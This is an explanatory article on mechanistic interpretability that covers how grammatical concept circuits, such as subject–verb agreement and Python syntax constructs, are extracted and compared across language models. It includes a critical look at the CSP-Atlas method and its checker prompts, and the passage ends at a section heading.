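# Extracting and comparing circuits for grammatical concepts across language models

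## What a concept circuit is

A concept circuit is a small part of a language model's network that handles one grammatical concept, such as subject–verb agreement in English or the `for` loop in Python. Finding these circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal values and connections. Researchers want to know whether a model that writes good English or working Python has parts devoted to grammatical structure or relies on surface cues, such as which words tend to appear together. They also want to know whether separately trained models develop corresponding parts, because findings about one model could then help them understand the next, and they wouldn't have to start again with each release.

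In the usual English example, "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" because the subject, "keys", is plural. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is a distractor because it is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, divide the task into three steps: the network has to detect the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the verb is due, and favour the matching verb form there.

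### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia-1b, the small open model whose agreement circuit Yao and colleagues mapped, each vector has 2,048 numbers.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in Pythia-1b. Every layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), and each block adds its output to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

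$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output of layer $i$. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the example the final position is "cabinet", so by then the vector at a singular noun has to contain the information that the subject was plural.

Only attention can move the plural signal from "keys" to another token. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information as their basic action. A head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. An MLP block works on each position by itself, so it can strengthen the plural signal at "keys" but cannot move it.

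### Two things called a neuron

An MLP block first multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix, which gives a longer list of values, and passes each value through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$. The plainest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix then brings the list back to the width of the residual stream. Leaving out details that vary between models:

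$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

An entry of $h$ is an MLP hidden neuron. An entry of $m$ is an MLP output dimension, a weighted sum of all the hidden neurons in the block. Papers call both of them neurons. Yao and colleagues and Arora and colleagues mean hidden neurons. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, a study of Python constructs, means output dimensions and states this outright. The counts for Pythia-1b show how much hangs on the choice of unit:

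| Unit | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 1 | 16 |
| Attention head | 8 | 128 |
| MLP output dimension | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| MLP hidden neuron | 8,192 | 131,072 |

A more important difference than the count is that the non-linear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, so the individual axes matter. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values (3, −3) into (3, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about (4.2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0).

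Layers only add to the residual stream, so its axes are in theory arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. An output of (3, 0), with one active dimension, might then become (2.1, 2.1), with two. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that a layer has a "privileged basis" when its architecture makes the axes special. It typically reserves the word "neuron" for such axes, which excludes output dimensions.

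*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports, however, that the stream's coordinates do have some special significance in real models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension. The choice of unit still affects circuit size. When Arora and colleagues extracted agreement circuits from Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output dimensions.

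### Two things called a circuit

The term comes from work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, consisting of features and the weighted connections between them. Features are properties of the input that the network represents. One circuit in the paper detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of the receptive field with wheels in the lower part. For language models, Arora and colleagues write a circuit as $C = (V, E)$, where the nodes $V$ are units and the edges $E$ stand for causal influence between them. They count the same neuron at the words "keys" and "cabinet" as two nodes. Many papers give the edges less attention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), for simplicity, identifies a circuit with its set of nodes.

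In this first sense, researchers identify a circuit by intervention. They change a set of units and see what happens to the verb. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches units off by setting them to zero or to their average over many inputs. Suppose a neuron's value is about 5 on almost every input and rises to 6 on plural subjects. Setting it to zero removes the plural signal, but also gives later layers a value they rarely received in training. Setting it to its average removes the signal and disturbs later layers less.

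Yao and colleagues measure a model's preference for the correct verb as the logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. In Pythia-1b, the average preference was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. When they held the 18 hidden neurons and one attention head of their circuit at average values, it fell to 0.76, or about 2 to 1. This ablation removed 78% of the preference ((3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48).

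In Wilam's *CSP-Atlas*, by contrast, a circuit is a set of output dimensions that are reliably active when a concept is present, whatever else the prompt contains. The circuit has no edges, and Wilam lists the lack of a causal test as a limitation.

The two definitions can pick out different units. A unit can be active on every `for` loop even though nothing later in the network depends on it. The network can also depend on a unit that is not active on the concept. Yao and colleagues describe the ten neurons at the subject position in their circuit as plural detectors. These neurons have high values on plural subjects, but their values on singular subjects are about the same as on words that are not nouns. A search for units active during singular agreement could easily miss them, even though their low values help the rest of the network distinguish "key" from "keys".

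The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes locating a circuit from confirming that it implements a general rule. Interventions can show that a circuit controls the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", but that circuit might work only for sentences built on the same template. Checking this requires testing the circuit on sentences with other structures.

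### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons in a network come close to representing a single concept, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and checked that it was not picking up some subtle property that cats and cars share. The 2026 survey illustrates polysemanticity in language with a neuron that fires for both plural nouns and comments in Python code.

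The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction spread over several neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) demonstrated this with very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was only rarely active, the network stored more of them, using directions that weren't all perpendicular, which caused some interference between features.

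Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition with colours. They represent three colours with two numbers by giving red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Different mixtures can then land on the same point. For example, a dark red, with red, green and blue in the amounts (1/3, 0, 0), lands on the same point as a salmon pink with the amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). But if no more than two of the three colours are ever present at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture. For a general version of the model, they prove that a simple readout can, with high probability, recover which features are active if the directions are spread out well enough and the number of active features stays below a limit of order $d/\log n$, for $n$ features in $d$ dimensions.

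Grammar seems to suit this arrangement, since any one sentence involves few of the things a model has to represent. The arrangement also means that a neuron in the agreement circuit may serve another function elsewhere, and ablating it may damage both functions. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use those directions, called SAE features, as units in place of neurons.

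### Why neuron 512 has no counterpart

Suppose that hidden neuron 512 in some layer of one model responds to plural subjects. Neuron 512 in another model is no more likely to do so than neuron 513 or neuron 4,000. An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron:

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias coming into neuron $j$, and $a_j$ holds the weights going out. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, changes only the order of the terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) therefore calls the order of neurons within a layer arbitrary. A layer of 8,192 neurons has 8,192! equivalent orderings (8,192 × 8,191 × … × 1), and nothing makes training runs that start from different random weights settle on the same one. Attention heads within a layer can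 be swapped in the same way. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that some parts of a transformer can be rotated as well as reordered without changing the model's output, so a unit in one of those parts may correspond to a combination of many units in another model.

Renumbering neurons would not be enough to match them across models. A neuron in one model may respond to both plural subjects and Python comments, while another model may combine plural subjects with something else. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) attributes the difficulty of direct comparison to such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Models also differ in shape. Pythia-410m, a smaller sibling of Pythia-1b, has 4,096 hidden neurons per layer, so it has no neuron 6,000 to compare. A single model can also change its arrangement during training. In Pythia-1b, two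 heads in layer 15 carried number to the verb early in training, but a head in layer 13 does so in the finished model, although accuracy on agreement barely changed in between.

### The universality hypothesis

Researchers have long conjectured that different networks might contain the same features and circuits, numbered differently. Olah and colleagues made this the third of three openly speculative claims in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described their evidence, which came from vision, as anecdotal. For example, neurons that detect curves had been found in four image networks of different design.

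They also wrote that better evidence would require identifying the same features in many models, then showing that the weights between those features have the same structure in each. Showing that two neurons fire on the same inputs would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features. If the claim held in its strongest form, they wrote, one could imagine a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, it would make sense to study a few important models and hope that they stopped changing every year.

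"Universal" has since acquired several meanings. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes notions of similarity at different levels of abstraction and tests a narrow one, whether individual neurons come to activate on the same inputs in models that differ only in their random starting point. This is presumably the smallest possible difference between models, so the result gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that also differ in other ways.

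### Starting from a behaviour or from a list

Most circuit research starts from a behaviour. For example, a researcher notices that a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and looks for the units responsible. This method yields detail and usually includes interventions, but it covers one behaviour in one model at a time. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) argues for starting with a fixed list of grammatical concepts and extracting a circuit for each one in every model. This list, called a concept inventory, gives the models a common basis for comparison. Python's grammar provides such a list, but for English someone has to choose the concepts. Wilam concedes that this comparison is coarser than comparing the models' internal geometry.

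Much of the comparison uses two simple statistics. One is the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number of distinct members in the two sets combined. For example, if the circuit for "The keys to the cabinet are" contains hidden neurons 3, 17, 512 and 900 of some layer, and the circuit for "The keys that the guard lost are" contains 17, 512 and 2,040 of the same layer, they share two of five distinct neurons, so the index is 0.4. The overlap expected by chance depends on the sizes of the sets. Two random sets that each contain half of a layer's neurons share about a quarter of the layer and together cover about three quarters, which gives an index of about 0.33. Because neuron numbering is arbitrary, the index is meaningful only for sets of units within one model, or between two models whose units have been matched.

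Spearman rank correlation gets round the numbering problem by never comparing units. It takes one score per concept from each model, such as the size of the concept's circuit as a share of the layer, replaces the scores with ranks, and asks whether the ranks agree. Some invented scores:

| Concept | Model A | Rank | Model B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.40 | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |
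| Plural nouns | 0.31 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Past tense | 0.12 | 3 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Relative clauses | 0.09 | 4 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Questions | 0.02 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a concept's two ranks and $n$ the number of concepts. Four concepts differ by one rank and one by none, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means reversed order, and unrelated rankings come out near 0. Halving every score in model B would leave $\rho$ at 0.8, and so would moving all of model B's circuits to different layers.

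## Listing the concepts and writing prompts that test them

A rank correlation between two models is meaningful only if each concept, such as "relative clauses", was scored with the same test in both. Each concept therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on any model's internals, since a neuron's index in one model doesn't identify a matching neuron in another. Each concept also needs prompts that isolate it, either by keeping it present while everything else varies or by changing only that concept. The measurement must also be possible on every model. Programming languages come closest to meeting these conditions.

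### Python's syntax tree as a list

Before running a program, Python turns it into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a nested description of the program's structure. For example, `for x in items: print(x)` becomes a `For` node with a target (`x`), something to loop over (`items`) and a body, which contains a `Call` node for `print(x)`. Whether some code contains a `For` node doesn't depend on any language model.

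*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, May 2026) uses 43 node types from Python's syntax tree and 63 builtins, which are functions, types and exceptions that Python offers without an import, such as `print`, `list` and `ValueError`. Both lists are selections, since Python has more than 50 types of statement and expression and well over 100 builtins.

Each prompt combines a node type with a builtin, such as a `for` loop with `bytearray`. A script generated many versions of each pair, with variable names drawn from five fields (finance, biology, gaming, physics and e-commerce). It placed about 40% of the snippets at the top level of the program, 30% inside a function and 30% inside a class method, and padded some with unrelated code. A unit that stays active across these versions is unlikely to be responding to a variable name or to the surrounding class. Wilam then discarded the versions that the model predicted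 worst and kept 50 per pair.

### Putting the keyword in the wrong place

Every `break` statement contains the word "break", so a unit that is active on all of them may only be detecting the word. Wilam's answer is a second set of prompts, called checker prompts, in which the keyword appears but the concept doesn't:

| Where the keyword appears | Checker prompt for `break` |
|---|---|
| In a string | `msg = "for break results"` |
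| In a comment | `x = 42  # break` |
| Inside a variable name | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| As a dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
| In printed text | `print("break time")` |

Each checker must be valid Python, contain the keyword as a token, and have no `Break` node in its syntax tree. A unit then counts as responding to the concept if it is active for the real statement and inactive for the checkers.

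Four of the five checkers put the keyword inside a string or a comment, so a unit that only distinguished running code from quoted text would pass as a concept unit for `break` and every other keyword. Wilam accepts that the five categories are incomplete and suggests adding docstrings, type annotations and f-strings, but docstrings and much of an f-string are also quoted text.

A harder test would use the keyword as code in a different grammatical role, which Python allows for some concepts. The list comprehension `[x * 2 for x in items]` contains the keyword `for`, but the parser records it as `ListComp`, with no `For` node. Likewise, `a if ready else b` produces no `If` node. `break` has only one role, so this test isn't possible for it.

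### From 106 concepts to 58

Wilam wrote checkers for 24 of the 43 node types and 34 of the 63 builtins. In *What, Where, and How* (July 2026), Wilam restricts the comparison between models to these 58 "testable" concepts in Python, and to 57 in Rust, a language with stricter syntax:

| Group | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained keyword constructs, such as `break` | 6 | 6 |
| Keyword constructs that need a body or other parts, such as `while` | 18 | 15 |
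| Builtins (Python) or objects (Rust) | 34 | 36 |
| Total | 58 | 57 |

The restriction excludes 19 Python node types, including assignment, arithmetic, comparison, function calls and list comprehensions. It is hard to write any program without these. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam argues that the model must represent them structurally because they have no keyword to detect. If so, the restriction removes some of the best evidence about structure.

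But a concept with no keyword can still have a surface cue. An ordinary assignment always contains `=`, and so does the function call `f(x=1)`, which assigns nothing and so could serve as a checker for assignment. Wilam also leaves out Rust's ownership operators, which help the compiler track what part of a program is responsible for a piece of memory, because the symbol can't be separated from the concept. But the symbols also appear without the concept, since Rust uses `*` for multiplication and `&` for a bitwise "and".

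Most of the remaining concepts are vocabulary. Builtins make up 59% of the Python list and objects 63% of the Rust list, so a correlation over "58 concepts" reflects how two models treat names like `print` and `list` more than how they treat loops. It's also unclear why 29 builtins dropped out, since Wilam's reason is that they lack a distinctive keyword, but every builtin has a name.

The lists of constructs for Python and Rust also don't match each other exactly. Wilam found seven pairings of constructs with equivalent roles: iteration, branching, loop control, function definition, module import, return and type definition. A grammar can determine the list for its own language, but someone has to judge that Python's `def` and Rust's `fn` are the same concept.

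### The missing pairs

*CSP-Atlas* describes its pairs as the full product of node types and builtins, and gives the total as 43 × 63 = 1,276, but 43 × 63 is 2,709. Wilam used the smaller number, since the data released on Hugging Face also has 1,276 pairs, with 50 prompts for each pair (63,800 in total). Wilam therefore tested 47% of the possible pairs. Neither the paper nor the notes accompanying the data explain which pairs are missing or why. Some would be awkward to write, because a `break` statement takes no argument and can't be applied to `int`.

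On average, each node type appeared with about 30 of the 63 builtins, and each builtin with about 20 of the 43 node types. The contexts can't have been split equally among the node types or the builtins, because 1,276 isn't divisible by 43 or 63.

This matters because Wilam keeps a unit in the circuit for `For` only if it is active with every builtin that the script combined with `For`, so an extra builtin can remove units but never add any. Suppose that an irrelevant unit has a 90% chance of being active with any given builtin. If those chances were independent, about 87 of a layer's 2,048 units would remain by chance after 30 builtins, but only about 3 after 63. The real chances aren't independent, so the true numbers could be quite different.

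Some of Wilam's circuits may therefore contain units that the full grid would have removed. Concepts with fewer contexts may also have larger circuits for that reason alone, which would distort a ranking by size. Wilam's main measure, the share of a circuit that is inactive for the bare keyword, could rise or fall. The finding that all 106 concepts kept a non-empty circuit is also less impressive with half the contexts. The released files name every pair, so anyone could count the contexts for each concept and recompute the circuits with the same number for each.

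### English has no parser to settle the list

For English, the standard list comes from Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*. It has 67 items, which they call paradigms, in 12 broader categories such as subject–verb agreement, ellipsis and quantifiers. Each paradigm has 1,000 minimal pairs, like this one:

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Extra length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability, so the two sentences have to match in length and word frequency. Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each paradigm, and a script filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items labelled with their grammatical properties. The sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them. Twenty people then judged five pairs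 from each paradigm, and the majority preferred the intended sentence 96.4% of the time. BLiMP leaves out two more paradigms that failed this check.

Warstadt and colleagues chose the paradigms more loosely. They write that there is "no agreed-upon set of core phenomena", and they used frequent appearance in textbooks as an informal guide. BLiMP's format also shaped the list, because it pairs sentences of equal length. Ellipsis leaves words out, so it rarely produces such a pair, and BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it. A circuit extracted with BLiMP's ellipsis sentences would be a circuit for those cases, not necessarily for ellipsis in general.

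Several paradigms can also test the same rule. English requires "that chair" and "those chairs", and BLiMP tests this both by changing the noun ("that chairs") and by changing the determiner ("those chair"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the units in seven models that best separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These two paradigms shared 86% of their units, more than any other pair, so listing them separately comes close to counting one concept twice.

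Determiner–noun agreement has eight paradigms and ellipsis has two, so a correlation that treats all 67 paradigms alike gives determiner–noun agreement four times the weight of ellipsis. Near-duplicates also make the sample look bigger than it is. The Python list has these problems to some extent, because `Import` and `ImportFrom` are separate node types that share a keyword.

The keyword problem also arises in English. One BLiMP category covers words like "ever", which need a suitable context, such as a negation. Its example contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". If every pair in a set contrasted "ever" with some other adverb, a unit that detected the word "ever" would separate them perfectly without representing the rule. The counterpart of a checker prompt would be "No truck has ever tipped over", where "ever" is grammatical.

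*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for having little structural variety and, often, implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that implausible meanings don't make the comparison unfair, because a sentence like "Sam ran around some glaciers" is just as odd as its ungrammatical partner. That seems right for comparing probabilities. The lack of variety is more serious for circuits, because units that recur across 1,000 sentences with one structure may be responding to that structure rather than to the grammatical concept.

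### The same concept in other languages

Researchers have built similar lists for other languages. RuBLiMP (2024) has 45 Russian datasets of 1,000 pairs each. It alters existing sentences using rules written by experts, instead of using templates as BLiMP does. SLING, a Chinese list of 38 paradigms, combines annotated sentences with templates. Such lists can include rules specific to their languages. For example, SLING tests whether a noun has the right classifier, a word that Chinese places between a number and a noun, and English has no equivalent rule to compare it with.

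*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025) covers 101 languages with over 128,000 sentence pairs, but tests only agreement between a subject and a finite verb or participle. Its automatic method finds a subject and its verb in Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with labelled grammatical relations, and swaps one of the words for a form that doesn't agree.

Before changing a verb's number to create an incorrect sentence, the researchers had to check that the change produces an error. In Dutch, when a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time. In Turkish it is plural only 16.1% of the time, because marking the plural on the verb is optional, so a Turkish version of "The boys walks" would be correct and more common than the version with a plural verb. When the subject is singular, however, Turkish verbs are singular about 97.5% of the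 time. Unlike in Dutch, number agreement in Turkish is therefore consistent only with singular subjects, and a difference between the two languages' circuits might reflect this rather than anything about the model.

The replacement forms come largely from UniMorph, a database of inflected words covering 183 languages. Each entry links a dictionary form and a set of grammatical labels to a spelling. English "saw" has four entries, one for the past tense of "see", one for the noun and two for the verb meaning to cut. According to *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (2018), UniMorph's labeling scheme has at least 212 labels in 23 categories, and its designers wanted each label to mean the same thing in every language.

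UniMorph is therefore the closest equivalent in human languages to Python's node types, but it covers only word forms. It has no entry for a relative clause, and a table of Turkish verb forms doesn't show that the plural is optional. Some of its labels are categories that only linguists use, to compare languages. These labels are convenient for listing concepts, but there's less reason to expect a model trained on one language to have a part for each.

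A list can also include concepts beyond this sense of grammar. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study a wider range of linguistic abilities, including metaphor and working out what an expression refers to. In a minimal pair for metaphor, such as "Her lawyer is a shark" and "Her pet is a shark", both sentences are grammatical. The one-word difference changes the meaning, so someone has to decide what counts as a metaphor.

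### Filters give each model its own test

Researchers often drop prompts that don't suit a model, so the same list of concepts can lead to different tests for different models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), a study of verb agreement, used two such filters. It started with verbs in 34 languages, mostly taken from UniMorph, and put them in prompts that require a present-tense form.

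The tokenizer filter kept a verb only if the two forms under comparison differed in their last token alone. Take the "I" and "you" forms of some Spanish verbs:

| Verb | "I" form | "you" form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *meter* (to put) | met·o | met·es | kept |
| *esconder* (to hide) | es·con·do | es·con·des | kept |
| *conocer* (to know) | con·oz·co | con·oces | dropped |

This filter is needed because the method copies internal values from one prompt to the other, so the tokens have to line up, and the grammatical choice has to fall on the token the model predicts next. But *conocer* is irregular in the "I" form, where its stem changes, so the filter could favour regular verbs. It would also keep different verbs for a model whose tokenizer splits words differently. Tokenizers don't follow grammatical boundaries. *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) divides words in 16 languages into their meaningful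 parts, and no such division would produce "con·oz·co".

The accuracy filter then removed prompts where the model gave the wrong form. This is sensible because a failed attempt may not use the agreement circuit. But the prompts left for a weak model probably contain only common verbs, while those left for a strong model also include rare ones. Part of any difference between the two models' circuits could then come from the verbs.

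After both filters, each remaining combination of language and model had between 96 and 2,400 prompts. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh dropped out, leaving 29 languages, and the BLOOM and Llama models were missing more languages than the others. The filters may also have kept easy verbs for one model or language and a broader range for another. Gidi and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by never comparing heads directly across models, but it could still affect their comparisons between languages within a model.

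Wilam's Python prompts have a milder version of the problem. Wilam used the model's predictions to choose which 50 prompts to keep for each pair, so another model would have led to a different set. The checkers also depend on the tokenizer. For example, `breakdown_count` contains the token "break" only if the tokenizer splits "breakdown" after "break".

One remedy is to drop an item for every model if it fails for any of them. Warstadt and colleagues did this with forms like "breaked", which some models in 2019 didn't have in their vocabulary. Filters could likewise keep only the prompts that pass in all models, but this could remove many prompts. If six models each kept a random 70% of the prompts, only about 12% would pass in all six. In practice models tend to fail on the same hard items, so more prompts would remain, but they would mostly be easy ones.

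## Extracting a circuit from neurons that are active whenever the concept is present

The simplest way to look for a concept's circuit is to run the model on prompts that contain the concept and on checker prompts that contain only its keyword, then compare which units are active. Wilam's *CSP-Atlas* does this for a small Python model from OpenAI that has 8 layers with 2,048 MLP output dimensions each. The method needs no training or interventions, so it can cover many concepts with little compute.

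### From prompts to a circuit

Wilam passes each prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and records the output of every layer's MLP block at the last token. A token in this kind of model can draw only on earlier tokens, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. Each prompt gives eight lists of 2,048 numbers.

A unit counts as active on a prompt if the absolute value of its activation exceeds a threshold ε. It counts as active for a combination, such as `for` with `list`, if it is active on at least a fraction C of that combination's 50 prompts. The choice of C matters because the prompts share other features. About 60% of them place the code inside a function or method, so a unit that only detected function bodies would pass with C at 50% but not at 80%.

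If $M_b$ is the set of units active for `For` with builtin $b$, the circuit for `For` is the intersection of these sets:

$$A = \bigcap_b M_b$$

Wilam calls this a universal circuit, meaning universal across contexts, not across models. For a builtin such as `list`, the intersection is over node types instead.

The checker prompts, about 50 for each concept, go through the same threshold and the same filter and give a second set, B. Comparing the two sets sorts the units into three groups. Concept-only units are in A but not in B, shared units are in both, and token-only units are in B but not in A. Wilam's main measurement is the share of the circuit that is concept-only:

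$$\text{concept fraction} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

Take an invented layer of ten units, with three builtins and C at 80%. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each unit is active:

| Unit | `for` with `list` | `for` with `range` | `for` with `sorted` | Checkers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | shared |
| 2 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 4 | concept-only |
| 3 | 84 | 92 | 86 | 10 | concept-only |
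| 4 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 | shared |
| 5 | 90 | 20 | 12 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 88 | token-only |
| 7 | 82 | 78 | 90 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 94 | 96 | 92 | 76 | concept-only |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 26 | 82 | token-only |

A contains units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. Three of these five are concept-only, so the concept fraction is 60%. Unit 5 is not in A because it responds to `list` and not to the loop.

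Unit 8 shouldn't really count as concept-only, since it is active on 76% of the checkers. It is counted that way because 76% is just short of the 80% needed to enter B. A high C keeps units out of B as well as A. With C at 50%, unit 8 becomes shared, unit 7 joins the circuit, and the concept fraction falls to 3/6, or 50%. With C at 20%, unit 10 joins as a shared unit and the fraction falls to 3/7, or 43%.

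### A model with sparse weights

Wilam describes OpenAI's model as having MLP blocks in which most units output exactly zero on any given input. This is true, though it isn't the kind of sparsity that sets the model apart. A threshold can therefore separate zero from non-zero outputs instead of dividing a continuous range at an arbitrary point.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has just a few connections. They restricted activations only mildly. At several places in the network, including the MLP output, the model keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero, so up to 512 of a layer's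 2,048 output dimensions are non-zero at any one token.

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes activation sparsity, where each feature is active only occasionally, from weight sparsity, where most weights are zero. If the features are neurons and residual-stream dimensions, weight sparsity implies that most features aren't connected to one another. Wilam's circuits contain no connections, so the method doesn't use the weight sparsity that Gao and colleagues designed the model to have.

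"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses 20 tasks in which a sparse model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. The circuit for each task is the smallest set of units found that still performs well when every other unit is held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. Deleting the circuit and keeping everything else badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

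The circuit for closing a string has two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quote, while the other has positive values for double quotes and negative values for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Wilam studied a closely related model. According to its model card, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, Gao and colleagues used this model to analyze bracket counting and variable binding. To decide whether a list should close with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and stores the result in one dimension of the residual stream. A nested list has more open brackets, so the average is higher. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close the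 list with the wrong number of brackets, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Wilam's measurement reads only MLP outputs, so it would miss the circuit for remembering whether a variable is a set or a string, which consists of channels in two attention heads. An absolute threshold would also treat the quote-type neuron as active for both kinds of quote, although the neuron's function is to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues tested whether each unit in their circuits could be reduced to two values, and found that this often worked but not for every task. One unit in the bracket circuit had three levels, for code outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

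A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a large fraction of the parameters in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. Weight-sparse models therefore seem easiest to understand through their connections.

### What Wilam found in the sparse model

Wilam repeated the extraction with three values of ε and three of C. The average concept fraction was higher for node types than for builtins at all nine settings. Each cell gives node types first and builtins second:

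| ε | C = 20% | C = 50% | C = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% / 0.4% | 3.4% / 1.2% | 8.3% / 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% / 1.5% | 8.5% / 1.5% | 8.5% / 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% / 0.5% | 9.9% / 0.5% | 9.8% / 0.3% |

At the lowest threshold, the fraction for node types rises fivefold as C goes from 20% to 80%, in the same direction as in the invented example. At the two higher thresholds, C makes almost no difference. Wilam also says that the ranking of individual concepts is stable across the settings, but gives no rank correlation.

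The layers differ a lot. With ε at 0.001 and C at 80%, the concept fractions were as follows, with layers numbered from 0 (the "self-contained" keywords are `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`):

| Layer | Self-contained keywords | Other keyword constructs | Builtins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
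| 3 | 23.1% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

Even at the peak layer, most of the units that are reliably active for a `break` statement or an import are also reliably active on the checkers. Wilam's main figure, 62.5% for the self-contained keywords, comes from the same layer with ε raised to 0.5, which keeps only the units with the largest values.

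Wilam ranks these in four tiers, from most to least concept-driven: node types with no keyword, self-contained keywords, other keyword constructs, and builtins. The top tier's ranking isn't based on measurement, because its 19 node types have no checkers and therefore no concept fraction.

### Units that are active on everything

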